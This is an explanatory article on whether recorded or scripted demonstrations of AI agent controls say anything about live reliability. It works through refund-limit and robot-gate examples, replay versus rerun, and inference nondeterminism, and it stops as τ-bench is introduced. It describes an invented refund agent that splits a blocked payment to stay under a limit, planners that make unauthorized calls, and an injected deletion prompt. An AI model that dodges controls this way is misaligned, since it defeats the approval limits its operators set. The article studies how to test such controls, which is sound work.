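# Fixed-Transcript Demonstrations and the Reliability of AI Agent Controls in Live Runs

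## What a fixed transcript shows and what a live model adds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to do things such as search files, send email, and move money. Companies that deploy agents limit them with control policies, each of which combines a rule on what the agent may do with a mechanism that enforces it, such as a spending limit and the software that blocks payments above it. Buyers and regulators want to see a control work before they rely on it. A governance demonstration shows a control working, either to them or to the readers of a paper.

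Governance demonstrations often consist of one run that someone recorded or scripted beforehand. The transcript of that run contains the messages, the tool calls, what the tools returned, and the control's decisions, and it is the same on every replay. A deployed agent can behave differently each time because its model generates every action afresh. The transcript shows only one of many possible runs, and sometimes a carefully chosen one.

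### From tokens to trajectories

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software takes the most probable token every time. Even at zero, the output often isn't repeatable, for numerical reasons related to how servers run models.

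Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request for a tool, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there until a stopping condition ends the run.

The sequence of actions and observations in one run is a trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as the opening text followed by model output, tool response, model output, tool response, and so on to the end. With a control in the loop there is one more link at each step. Let hₖ be everything that has happened before step k, gₖ the model's output, dₖ the control's decision and rₖ the response from the surroundings (databases, customers, other software). Then the probability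 of a whole trajectory τ is a product over its steps:

P(τ) = ∏ₖ M(gₖ | hₖ) · C(dₖ | hₖ, gₖ) · E(rₖ | hₖ, gₖ, dₖ)

M is the model, C is the control and E is the surroundings. If C is a fixed rule, it always makes the same decision for a given input, but M can still produce many different outputs. A single task therefore produces a distribution over trajectories. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) concludes that "there is no single behavior to verify" before an agent is deployed.

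The same model often acts differently when it repeats a task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. With only three tools available, they produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested richer tool calls by giving six models 19 office-type tasks, ten times each. Its simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the choice and order of tools scored 0.87, but the arguments passed to them scored only 0.69. About 60% of the divergences began in the first two steps.

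Yagubyan found the variation in arguments mostly harmless, since lookups for "Alice" and "alice" return the same person. That may not be true for controls. If payments are limited to $500, changing the argument from 480 to 520 puts the payment over the limit.

### A refund agent and its transcript

Payments are a natural test case. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the UK's financial regulator worries chiefly about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, at speed and scale. So take an invented shop whose agent handles refunds. The rule is that the agent must not pay out more than $500 on an order without a manager's approval. The control sits between the agent and the payment tool and checks each payment request. A transcript from the shop's demonstration might go like this:

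1. A customer complains that a $740 espresso machine arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, and the database confirms the price and the delivery date.
2. The agent calls the refund tool for $740. The control finds no approval on file, blocks the payment and returns a message that refunds above $500 need a manager.
3. The agent files an approval request with the order number and the customer's photographs.
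4. The agent tells the customer that a manager will decide within a day. The run ends, and no money has moved.

It is a good demonstration because the agent tried to break the rule and the control stopped it. But the model only happened to produce step 3. In another run, given the same message about the $500 limit, it might produce a refund call for $400 and then one for $340. Each is under the limit, so the control would pass both, and the customer would have $740 that no manager approved.

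Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a control that can work this way. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway outside the agent's code that checks every tool request against written policies. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the result of a policy check depends only on who makes the request, for which tool, at which gateway, and on the data that come with it. Unless someone supplies a running total, a $400 refund passes regardless of how much the agent paid out a minute earlier. Kaptein and colleagues would give the control the agent's whole path so far as an input. It could then count earlier refunds, though it might still miss a $240 gift voucher issued through another tool.

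### Two claims

People who watch the demonstration can draw either of two conclusions. Let τ* be the recorded trajectory, and let V(τ) be 1 if the agent breaks the rule in trajectory τ and 0 otherwise.

The replay claim is that the control gave the right answer at every step of one trajectory:

C(hₖ*, gₖ*) = the correct decision, for each step k of τ*, and so V(τ*) = 0

The live claim is that the violation rate, the share of live runs in which the agent breaks the rule despite the control, stays below some stated level ε:

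Pr[V(τ) = 1] ≤ ε, with τ drawn from the distribution that M, C and E produce together

Only the live claim is relevant to whether the shop should switch the agent on, and the recording provides very little support for that claim. The recording fixes the model's outputs and the tools' responses, so M and E drop out of the calculation, leaving only C at the few points τ* passes through.

Kaptein and colleagues state a version of the live claim for a whole fleet of agents, in which the expected number of rule-breaking tasks must stay under a risk budget B. They add that the violation rate means little without a report of how many tasks the agent still completes, because a control that blocks everything has a violation rate of zero and is useless.

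The replay claim is still the right one for testing the control as a component, and fixed inputs are the right way to test it. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets a $1,000 limit on refunds and has the user test it by hand, with no model involved, by sending a $500 request that should pass and a $2,000 request that should fail. Fixed requests also find errors that live runs could miss for months. The example in *Understanding Cedar policies* has a requirement of "$500 or less", but the code beneath it reads amount < 500. A single request for exactly $500 exposes the error, because the policy refuses it.

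*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), a paper on restraining agents, argues that one stage of its system can only be tested on a fixed collection of captured dangerous outputs, because a live model may not produce the same dangerous output twice. The argument is sound for that stage, but testing on a fixed collection doesn't show how often dangerous outputs occur or what the agent does after one is blocked.

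Some papers carefully separate claims about whether controls work as specified from claims about whether they are reliable in live runs. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), which concerns an assistant for electricity control rooms, evaluates only whether its mechanisms enforce their requirements as specified. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), a governance framework for relational agents, separates its deterministic benchmark from a set of 60 live generations and does not treat the live generations as evidence of reliable behavior. This caution is justified because the 60 generations cover ten scenarios, three conditions and two models, with only one generation per combination.

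Even the replay claim is shaky for some controls. Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, use a second language model to judge each proposed tool call. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent. The judge allows an email of unreleased results to the company's controller, but blocks one to an outside investor and a deletion prompted by hidden text in a document. A Google engineer warns that the judge's verdicts "may vary". C is then a probability distribution too, and the same recorded email could get a different verdict on a later replay. *Think Before You Act* (2026) makes the same point about rules within the agent's reasoning, where the same compliance question can get different answers in different runs.

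### Replay and rerun

A replay feeds recorded model outputs through the system again, without any new sampling from the model. A rerun starts the same task again with a live model. Published systems use "replay" for both, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, complains of exactly this, and then has to split the word four ways. NovaFabric records agent runs as sealed evidence for auditors and offers four "replay modes":

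| NovaFabric's mode | Model | Tools | Guarantee | Replay or rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | live, same weights | live | identical output only if the original run was deterministic | rerun |
| Mocked (the default) | recorded responses | live, with stubs for risky actions | identical model inputs, if the application code depends on nothing outside the recording | replay |
| Semantic | live, possibly another model | live | none; a judge model compares meanings | rerun |
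| Forensic | no call | no call | nothing executes; an auditor inspects the record | neither |

NovaFabric's mocked mode substitutes the model's recorded responses but not the tools'. It made no live model calls in ten test scenarios, as intended, but only two of ten tool-using workloads ran to completion because the tools' responses were not substituted. A mocked replay of the refund transcript would still query the shop's live order database, and if the order had changed since the recording, the run could fail for reasons unrelated to the model or the control.

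ActiveGraph, the system described in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), stores every model and tool response in a log and serves them back during replay. Its bundled demonstration, which does investment research on three companies, has 671 events and 103 model calls, and two runs of it give logs that match byte for byte. Nakajima attributes this repeatability to the log and says it is "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible".

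ActiveGraph also shows how a single run can be part replay and part rerun. In its default mode, it calls the model again for any step whose prompt has been edited, while a strict mode raises an error at the first event that differs from the record. A user can also fork a run, which takes everything up to a chosen event from the log and runs the model live from there. The refund shop could fork its transcript just after the blocked payment, let the model continue a few hundred times, and count how often it splits the sum. Anyone who reads that a vendor "replayed" an agent therefore needs to know whether the model was live, and from which step.

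### Where the gap comes from, and a sum

Four things can separate the replay claim from the live one:

- Selection of the run: whoever shows a transcript may have picked it from many, and *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in office software, finds that a high-variance model can look strong or weak depending on the run one selects.
- Sampling variation: the model draws its outputs anew each time, so the next run can reach a point that the control never faced in the recording.
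- The control's effect on later actions: a block changes the text from which the model continues, and constraints can push an agent onto paths that, as Kaptein and colleagues warn, nobody anticipated.
- Conditions the recording lacks: live customers bring other amounts, other arguments and sometimes hostile instructions, and the database may be slow or wrong that day.

Sampling variation alone can mislead an honest vendor. Suppose that 97% of the refund agent's live runs comply with the rule. If the vendor reruns the agent ten times instead of relying on one recording, the chance that all ten runs are clean is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. But if the shop uses the agent for 1,000 requests a day, the agent will break the rule about 30 times a day, and the chance of a day without a violation is less than one in a trillion.

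Ten clean runs don't rule out a high violation rate. An agent that breaks the rule in a fifth of its runs will still complete ten in a row without a violation about 11% of the time. Ruling out small violation rates takes hundreds or thousands of runs.

The calculation also overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that the vendor's ten runs are independent and come from the same mix of requests as the shop's thousand. If all the violations come from the few customers with expensive orders who argue after the block, a vendor who reruns a $40 refund will get a clean result no matter how many times they run it, because the violation rate on that task is zero.

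## A robot governance demonstration that replays identically 1,000 times

The refund calculation assumed that the vendor's ten runs were independent. A thousand replays of one script aren't independent, though they can easily look like a thousand tests. *Bounded-Fidelity Sim-as-Demo-Stage* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a governance demonstration whose log is byte-for-byte identical on every replay. This robotics paper makes a good case study because its engineering is useful and it openly states most of its limits.

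### The cup and the gates

The paper opens with a story in which a senior engineer watches a startup's demonstration. A simulated robot arm picks up a red cup, carries it across a worktable and puts it on a tray. According to the pitch, a language model drives the arm. A "governance bridge" between the model and the arm passes each command through a series of software gates. The admission gate checks whether the request may enter, the policy gate checks whether current limits allow it, and the contract gate checks whether it fits the declared interface of the skill it calls. The audit gate logs the outcome.

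The first run succeeds. Its log has four entries (locate the cup, move to it, grasp it, place it), and all four commands pass. The second run uses the same script and the same random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator and normally makes its choices repeatable. This time the simulator computes a brief force of 87 newtons as the gripper closes. The cup slips, hits the edge of the table and triggers a force limit, and the log gains a recovery action the presenter never mentioned. The engineer can't tell whether the bridge or the simulator is at fault.

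Qin and colleagues blame the simulator's contact physics, the calculation of forces between touching objects, so they switch it off while the arm carries the cup. The simulator, MuJoCo, has a kind of object called a mocap (motion capture) body, whose position an outside program can set directly. Once the grasp command has passed the gates, a 220-line adapter treats the cup as a mocap body. At every time step, it gives the cup the gripper's position and orientation, plus a fixed offset, so the cup can't slip. The place command turns the cup back into an ordinary object, subject to normal physics as it was before the grasp.

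The paper's software compares replays by writing each log in a standard format, leaving out the clock times, and computing a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the log changes. Audit-log stability is the share of replays that have the most common hash. Each replay uses the same commands, but the simulator recomputes the physics every time.

### One log against 584

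With contact physics off during the carry, 1,000 replays produced one distinct log. With contact physics on, 1,000 replays produced 584 distinct logs, and only seven replays shared the most common one, a divergence rate of 99.3%. From five replays by hand, Qin and colleagues had expected 30–40%. They then varied the conditions:

| Test | Replays | Contact physics off during the carry | Contact physics on |
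|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions throughout | 1,000 each | 1 distinct log | 584 distinct logs |
| Simulation time step of 1, 2, 5 or 10 ms | 200 per setting | 1 distinct log | 98.5% divergence at every setting |
| Grasp and release up to 10 steps early or late | 1,400 | 1 distinct log | – |
| One, two or three cups in sequence | 500 per number of cups | 1 distinct log for each number | – |
| Timing and cup tests again on a second computer | 2,900 | same logs as on the first | – |

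The timing test is less demanding than it looks because the script sets the cup down at a fixed target, the arm barely moves during the release, and the software rounds the cup's position to the nearest millimeter, which removes small shifts. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a harder test in which the arm is already pulling away as the gripper opens.

A stable log helps a programmer who changes one line of the policy gate and wants to know whether the bridge now behaves differently, because a new hash shows that the change had an effect. If 99% of replays differ anyway, the programmer can't draw that conclusion and may mistake a bug for simulator noise. Qin and colleagues want a faulty bridge to be "*reliably* wrong" so that reviewers can see the fault and discuss it. They call a stable log necessary for a reproducible benchmark but not sufficient to show that the bridge is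 correct. They also list uses for which their method is harmful: checking whether simulated behavior carries over to a real robot, training a robot to handle objects, and measuring how well a gripper holds on.

I would put less weight on the paper's explanation of the noise, which is that fixed seeds stop working at contact in practically any serious physics engine. *Simulation*, a chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, states that "MuJoCo simulations are deterministic", and another edition of the documentation lists one exception, sensor noise that the user can turn on. For a rival simulator, Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* says that results with rigid objects are identical on the same hardware and software version. So the first difference between two replays probably came from somewhere else, perhaps a command that arrived one step late, and the collision then magnified it. The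 MuJoCo chapter notes that small differences can grow exponentially as a simulation steps forward.

It's also unclear how much the 584 logs differ in ways that matter to governance, because the paper doesn't report how many contain a different gate decision. Its explanation of the timing test implies that the log includes the cup's rounded position, so many of the logs may differ only in where the cup came to rest. Comparing only the gate decisions would answer this, and might show that nobody needs to switch the physics off.

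### Why a thousand replays are one observation

The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of [0.997, 1.000] for its 1,000 identical logs. The interval estimates the probability that the next replay will have the same hash, though a hurried reader could take it to mean that the control works at least 99.7% of the time.

If a live agent has violation rate v, the chance that 1,000 independent runs all comply is (1 − v)¹⁰⁰⁰. For an agent that breaks the rule in a fifth of its runs, that chance is about 10⁻⁹⁷, so 1,000 clean runs would rule such an agent out. If someone instead records one run of the same agent and replays it 1,000 times, the chance that every replay complies is 1 − v, or 80%, the same as for a single replay, because only the original run could have varied. The 1,000 clean replays therefore provide the same evidence as one clean run, which excludes, with 95% confidence, only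 violation rates above 95%.

The interval depends only on the number of replays. The paper uses the Wilson formula, which gives a lower limit of n/(n + 3.84) when all n trials succeed. This is 0.996 for 1,000 replays, slightly below the published figure, and 0.999996 for a million. At 3.4 seconds per replay, a computer could run a million in about 40 days, but the results would show nothing about the gates that the first replay had not.

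The cup demonstration is weaker evidence about a live agent than a recorded run would be, because somebody scripted its commands. A script written to pass will always pass, whatever v is. The 1,000 replays therefore amount to one observation of how the bridge handles four commands, and they include no observations of a language model.

All four commands are also permitted. A bridge with a bug that made it approve everything would grant the same four requests and could write the same log all 1,000 times. To show that the control restrains anything, the script would need at least one request that the bridge should refuse.

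In another paper, *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe the runtime software that the cup demonstration runs on. They tested its permission checks with 18 types of request in each of 100 trials, and all 1,800 checks gave the right answer. They call this result "deterministic by construction" and say that the test verifies the implementation rather than establishing a statistical claim. The same interpretation applies to the 1,000 identical logs.

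### What the stability proposition assumes

The paper also makes a general argument for stability. Its second proposition states that the log will be identical across replays if the contact solver is the only source of randomness and the bridge logs events according to the commands it receives, without using contact forces or clock times.

The first condition excludes a language model that samples its outputs. If a live model replaced the script, on some runs it might look for the cup twice, approach from another side or pick up a different cup. The logs would then differ even with the physics switched off, and the proposition wouldn't apply. The formal definition of stability covers different seeds, but the replays all use a single seed, 12345.

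The hash also stops being a useful measure with a live model. A well-behaved agent that does the job in 50 acceptable ways will produce 50 different logs, while an agent that breaks the same rule in the same way every time could produce just one. Someone has to check each log against the rules and count the violations.

AEROS deliberately tests with a planner that follows fixed rules instead of a language model, so that variation in a model's answers doesn't blur the comparison between designs. That is a sensible way to compare designs, but the paper adds that a model such as GPT-4 or Claude can replace the planner in deployment, and the gates are meant to restrain whichever planner is used.

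This matters most for investor demonstrations, which Qin and colleagues list as a proper use alongside benchmarks, regression tests and teaching. For investors, they write, "Reproducibility is the deliverable; physics realism is decorative." A scripted run can show an investor what the gates do and how the log looks. But the startup in the opening story is pitching a robot driven by a language model, so an investor will naturally want to know whether the gates work when the model chooses the commands. To avoid misleading investors, the startup would have to say plainly that the commands were scripted and that the cup couldn't fall.

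The second run spoiled the demonstration, but it was the only one in which a safeguard had to act. The gates had nothing to stop in the first run, whereas in the second the slip was followed by a tripped force limit and a recovery action. The 87-newton spike may well be an artifact of the simulator, but real grippers drop things, and buyers need to know what the control does when that happens. Adding a deliberate slip at the same step of every replay could keep the log stable and still test the recovery.

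### Random trials without a language model

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports 1,000 randomized trials of a control layer for robots, so its trials do differ from one another. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions. When something went wrong partway through a permitted action, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer.

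The design allows a language model to propose the actions, but the evaluation section names none. Each trial draws its contents at random:

- one of six skills, with equal probability;
- one of four environments, such as a relaxed simulation or a space shared with people, each with its own rules;
- in half of the trials, an unauthorized request, which lacks a permission, enters a forbidden zone or involves a restricted object;
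- in the other half, one of six problems during execution, such as too much force or a person who comes too close.

The hardware and running time also suggest that a random-number generator chose the actions. The full set of experiments, 240,000 trials by the paper's count, took about four and a half hours on a desktop processor with no graphics card. That is roughly 15 trials a second, which leaves little time to run a language model for each one.

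The 96.2% is still informative about the gates. In a breakdown of 1,000 trials, the gates blocked 490 unauthorized requests, let 17 through and never blocked a legitimate one. The 17 misses came from violations that depend on context, such as using a skill that is allowed in general but not in the current environment. Two simpler filters modeled on earlier systems also scored 96.2%.

But 96.2% is an average over a mix of requests that the authors chose, and they acknowledge that violations in real use wouldn't be spread so evenly. If a language model's forbidden requests were mostly context-dependent, the gates would miss more than 3.8% of them. The model might also respond to a refusal by trying another way to do the same thing, and the evaluation doesn't describe any agent doing this.

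A more basic problem with the 22.2% is that the simulation's monitor detects each violation with a probability the authors set in advance (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment), without analyzing any sensor data. Those probabilities average 0.60, and the measured detection rate was 61.3%. The experiment therefore largely reproduces its input, and the rate of unsafe continuation follows from that input.

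Qin and colleagues raise the worry about circularity themselves and respond by varying the preset probability from 0 to 1. As it increases, detection rises from 0% to 96.4% and unsafe continuation falls from 79.6% to zero. I don't think this resolves the worry, since a circular test would give the same pattern. Oddly, unsafe continuation is 79.6% when the watching component detects nothing, but 100% in systems without the component. About a fifth of the violations therefore drop out of the count for some reason other than detection.

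In the notation of the trajectory formula, the cup demonstration fixes M, the model, and most of E, the surroundings. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* lets both vary, but its M is a random choice among six skills, and part of C, the control, is a weighted coin flip. Unlike the cup replays, its trials are separate observations, but they are observations of a made-up agent.

### A language model with one run per scenario

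*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) does put a language model in the loop. It tested four robot planners on 125 scenarios in simulated homes, each with a complication such as a restricted skill, a degraded sensor, a failed grasp, a mid-task software upgrade or a human who tells the robot to stop.

Here the scoring compares each log with what the rules required in that scenario. In the paper's worked example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it can't see and needs a supervisor's approval to open the cabinet. If the planner opens the cabinet without approval and finds the mug, it completes the task, but the benchmark records a violation. A log hash wouldn't reveal that violation, because it only shows whether two logs are the same.

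In the 25 scenarios about restricted skills, an average of 34% of skill calls were unauthorized when the planner's only goal was to finish the task. With a governance filter, the same planner made no unauthorized calls, but the share of tasks completed across all 125 scenarios fell from 89.6% to 69.6%.

*EmbodiedGovBench* argues that a benchmark in which nothing goes wrong "would systematically overestimate governability", so it deliberately injects failed grasps, among other faults. This argument raises a concern about the cup demonstration, whose design prevents the cup from slipping.

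*EmbodiedGovBench* uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, as its planner, at temperature zero and with one random seed. The paper reports how much scores vary across scenarios, but not across repeated live runs of the same scenario. A robot that asks for approval in the one recorded attempt might open the cabinet without asking in the next, and the published scores would be the same either way.

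## The same prompt sent 1,000 times at temperature zero

*EmbodiedGovBench* ran GPT-4o at temperature zero, but a second attempt could still be useful, because the same prompt can produce different text even at that setting. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

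All 1,000 answers are identical for the first 102 tokens, which end with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". At token 103, 992 of them continue with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so at least 72 must come from later splits among the 992. When the lab changed the order in which the server adds up numbers, all 1,000 answers were identical.

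### How other customers' requests change an answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common for running language models. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. But if the computer starts with 1 and adds the two small numbers one at a time, each result rounds back down to 1, so the total is 1.

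A model does an enormous number of these additions for every token. Rounding turns into a different answer in five steps:

1. A server processes many customers' requests together, in a batch, to make full use of its GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic). Batches get larger when the server is busy.
2. The size of the batch affects how a GPU divides up the work. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can do a whole sum by itself. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum between several cores and then adds their subtotals.
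3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, so the rounding changes, and with it the probabilities of the next token.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, a small change can put the other one ahead. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.
5. The model chooses every later token based on the text so far, so from then on the two answers continue from different texts.

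A kernel is a small program that does a calculation on a GPU. A batch-invariant kernel adds up a request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab used these kernels to get 1,000 identical answers.

The lab rejects the more common explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, and quotes Yuan and colleagues' paper as one example of it. The lab points out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same bits. A server that received the same set of requests would also give the same answers, but no customer controls what the other customers send. An agent may therefore repeat itself perfectly when a vendor demonstrates it on a quiet test server, but not when the shop that buys it puts it to use.

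The Feynman split was harmless because Queens is in New York City. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, shows that changing the order of additions can also change the meaning of the output. Zhu gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a Chinese prompt that means "a friend called yesterday" and changed only the order in which one layer of the model added up six numbers for each value it computed. The possible orders fell into 360 groups, of which 202 led to a story about layoffs, 113 to one about hiring and 45 to something else. Zhu used a rounding method that the software does not normally use. With the normal method, the order made no difference in the cases tested. The experiment therefore shows that rounding can change what a text is about, but not how often it does.

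### Different hardware, different scores

In work presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects change test scores. They gave four models math and programming problems at temperature zero on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

The largest effect was on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, and its answer length had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In a 32-bit format (FP32), which rounds far less, both figures were zero. The accuracy of two models that answer without long reasoning varied by less than two points.

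The 9.15 points are less dramatic than they sound, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500's 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, though its text differed between setups on more than 90% of them. In FP32, the text differed on 2.2% of the problems.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found the same pattern when they changed only the server load. The text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions changed on 790 of 1,319 grade-school math problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. Math scores are a poor measure of how much an agent's actions would vary, because they count only the final answer, while a control on an agent has to deal with every tool call.

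Customers of hosted models see the variation too. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

### What determinism costs, and who can have it

Making a model's output deterministic has slowed it down. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a small model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts on an ordinary server, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. That same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular open-source program for running models on a server. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic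 output could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggested that this might be why people mostly used deterministic modes for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (August 2026) still reported a loss of up to 74%.

Detent, which came out in November 2026, removes most of that slowdown. Ordinary serving software picks the fastest kernel for each batch, so the order of addition can change even if each kernel is batch-invariant. The built-in deterministic modes solve this by using one conservative kernel for each type of calculation. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes in advance the few batch-dependent values used to choose among them. On average it takes 4–17% longer per token than an ordinary server, while the built-in modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Determinism is now practical for a company that runs an open-weight model on its own GPUs.

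Companies that use the leading models over the internet mostly can't get deterministic output, because they can't set the temperature to zero. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that involves reasoning, and they can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave the setting out. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed. Even when Anthropic's models accepted a temperature of zero, Anthropic warned developers that the results "will not be fully deterministic".

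Some hosted services offer repeatable output. Cohere lets developers supply a seed, and consecutive requests with the same seed produce the same tokens. Cohere doesn't guarantee this in the long term, because a model update may change what a seed produces.

### A refund agent at temperature zero

Suppose the refund shop runs its own model on a fully deterministic server. Someone might then argue that setting the temperature to zero makes the demonstration valid, because the agent will behave in live runs exactly as it did in the recording.

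If a violation is always the less likely choice, with a 3% chance at each step, an agent at temperature zero will never commit it. But the shop can't tell from one recording whether this is true of its agent.

Suppose that after the control blocks the $740 refund, the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to filing the approval request, as in the recording, and splitting the refund into $400 and $340. The table gives invented probabilities for the demonstration and for three slightly different situations. At temperature 1, the software picks each option at random according to its probability.

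| Situation | Files a request | Splits the refund | Violations in 1,000 runs at temperature 0 | Violations in 1,000 runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstration | 52% | 48% | 0 | about 480 |
| The customer writes "smashed" instead of "broken" | 49% | 51% | 1,000 | about 510 |
| The database also returns the delivery time | 53% | 47% | 0 | about 470 |
| The shop installs a new version of the model | 46% | 54% | 1,000 | about 540 |

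The probabilities barely change from row to row, but at temperature zero the number of violations in 1,000 runs jumps between 0 and 1,000. A vendor who tested only the demonstration, rerunning it 1,000 times at temperature zero, would get a perfect record, much like the robot's 1,000 identical logs, and would miss the danger. At temperature 1, the vendor would almost certainly see a violation within ten runs, since the chance of ten clean runs in a row is about 1 in 700.

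Determinism also changes what the violation rate depends on. Let x stand for everything about a refund case that the agent doesn't control, such as the customer's messages, the order and the contents of the database. With a deterministic model and a fixed control, each x leads to exactly one trajectory, τ(x), and the violation rate becomes:

Pr[V(τ) = 1] = Σₓ p(x) · V(τ(x))

Here p(x) is the share of the shop's cases that look exactly like x, and V is 1 for a violation, as before. The model no longer adds any randomness, but cases still vary from customer to customer. The demonstration shows that V is 0 for a single x. The shop will probably never see that x again, because the text the model reads includes the order number and date, which will be different for the next customer.

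A deterministic agent can give the same wrong answer every time. In Xin and colleagues' math test, SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same text for a given problem at every load, and 93.63% of its answers were correct, so it got the same 84 problems wrong each time. The ordinary server's text varied, and it scored between 93.7% and 94.0%.

Repeated mistakes could be worse for the shop than random ones. If customers choose "item arrived broken" from a menu, many of them will send almost the same text, and an agent that mishandles it may get it wrong for all of them. A customer who finds a wording that gets a refund without approval can also expect it to work again and can tell other people about it.

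### What determinism is good for

Determinism is very useful after something has gone wrong, so *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes too far in arguing that developers shouldn't aim for deterministic inference at all. If the refund agent split a payment last Tuesday and the shop saved everything the model received, deterministic inference lets the shop's engineers run the model again and get the same split. NovaFabric's exact mode needs a deterministic server for the same reason.

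The engineers can then change one thing at a time. They might reword the control's message from "refunds above $500 need a manager" to "a manager must approve any further refund on this order" and run the case again. If the agent now asks for approval, the new wording caused the change. On an ordinary server, the agent might have behaved differently just because fewer customers were online. The engineers would still have to try the new message on many other cases, since it could fix this one and cause a failure in another.

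Outsiders also benefit. Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with the same setup can rerun a request and check the output bit for bit. An auditor could use this to confirm that a vendor's transcript came from the stated model and that nobody edited the model's words. The check wouldn't reveal how many other runs the vendor made and left out.

The auditor would need the same model and server settings, and probably the same type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different GPU designs, and proposes slower but more portable arithmetic to fix this.

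None of this requires temperature zero, because a deterministic server that starts from the same seed will make the same random picks. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 from each of three models, and every answer was identical, bit for bit, when they repeated it in a different batch. The refund vendor could use such a server to run the agent on many cases with many seeds, count the violations and publish the seeds. An auditor could then rerun any case, including those in which the agent broke the rule.

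Yuan and colleagues also prefer many sampled runs to a single run at temperature zero, if the tester has the resources. When they sampled 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem and averaged the scores, the standard deviation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 0.37 points across six setups, compared with 9.15 points across 12 setups for single runs at temperature zero.

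## τ-bench and the difference between pass@k and pass^k

An average over many runs is steadier than the score of a single run, but it can hide how an agent's failures are spread across tasks, which a buyer needs to know. Suppose two refund agents each follow the rules in 80% of their runs. One occasionally fails on every kind of request, while the other handles most requests perfectly and gets the same few wrong every time. Pass@k and pass^k can tell these agents apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

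pass^k comes from τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), a test of customer-service agents that Shunyu Yao and three colleagues introduced in June 2024.

### A simulated customer and a check of the database

The original τ-bench has 115 tasks at an online store and 50 at an airline. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ-bench*, an overview of the benchmark, describes how a run works:

- The agent reads the company's written policy and uses tools to look up or change orders and reservations.
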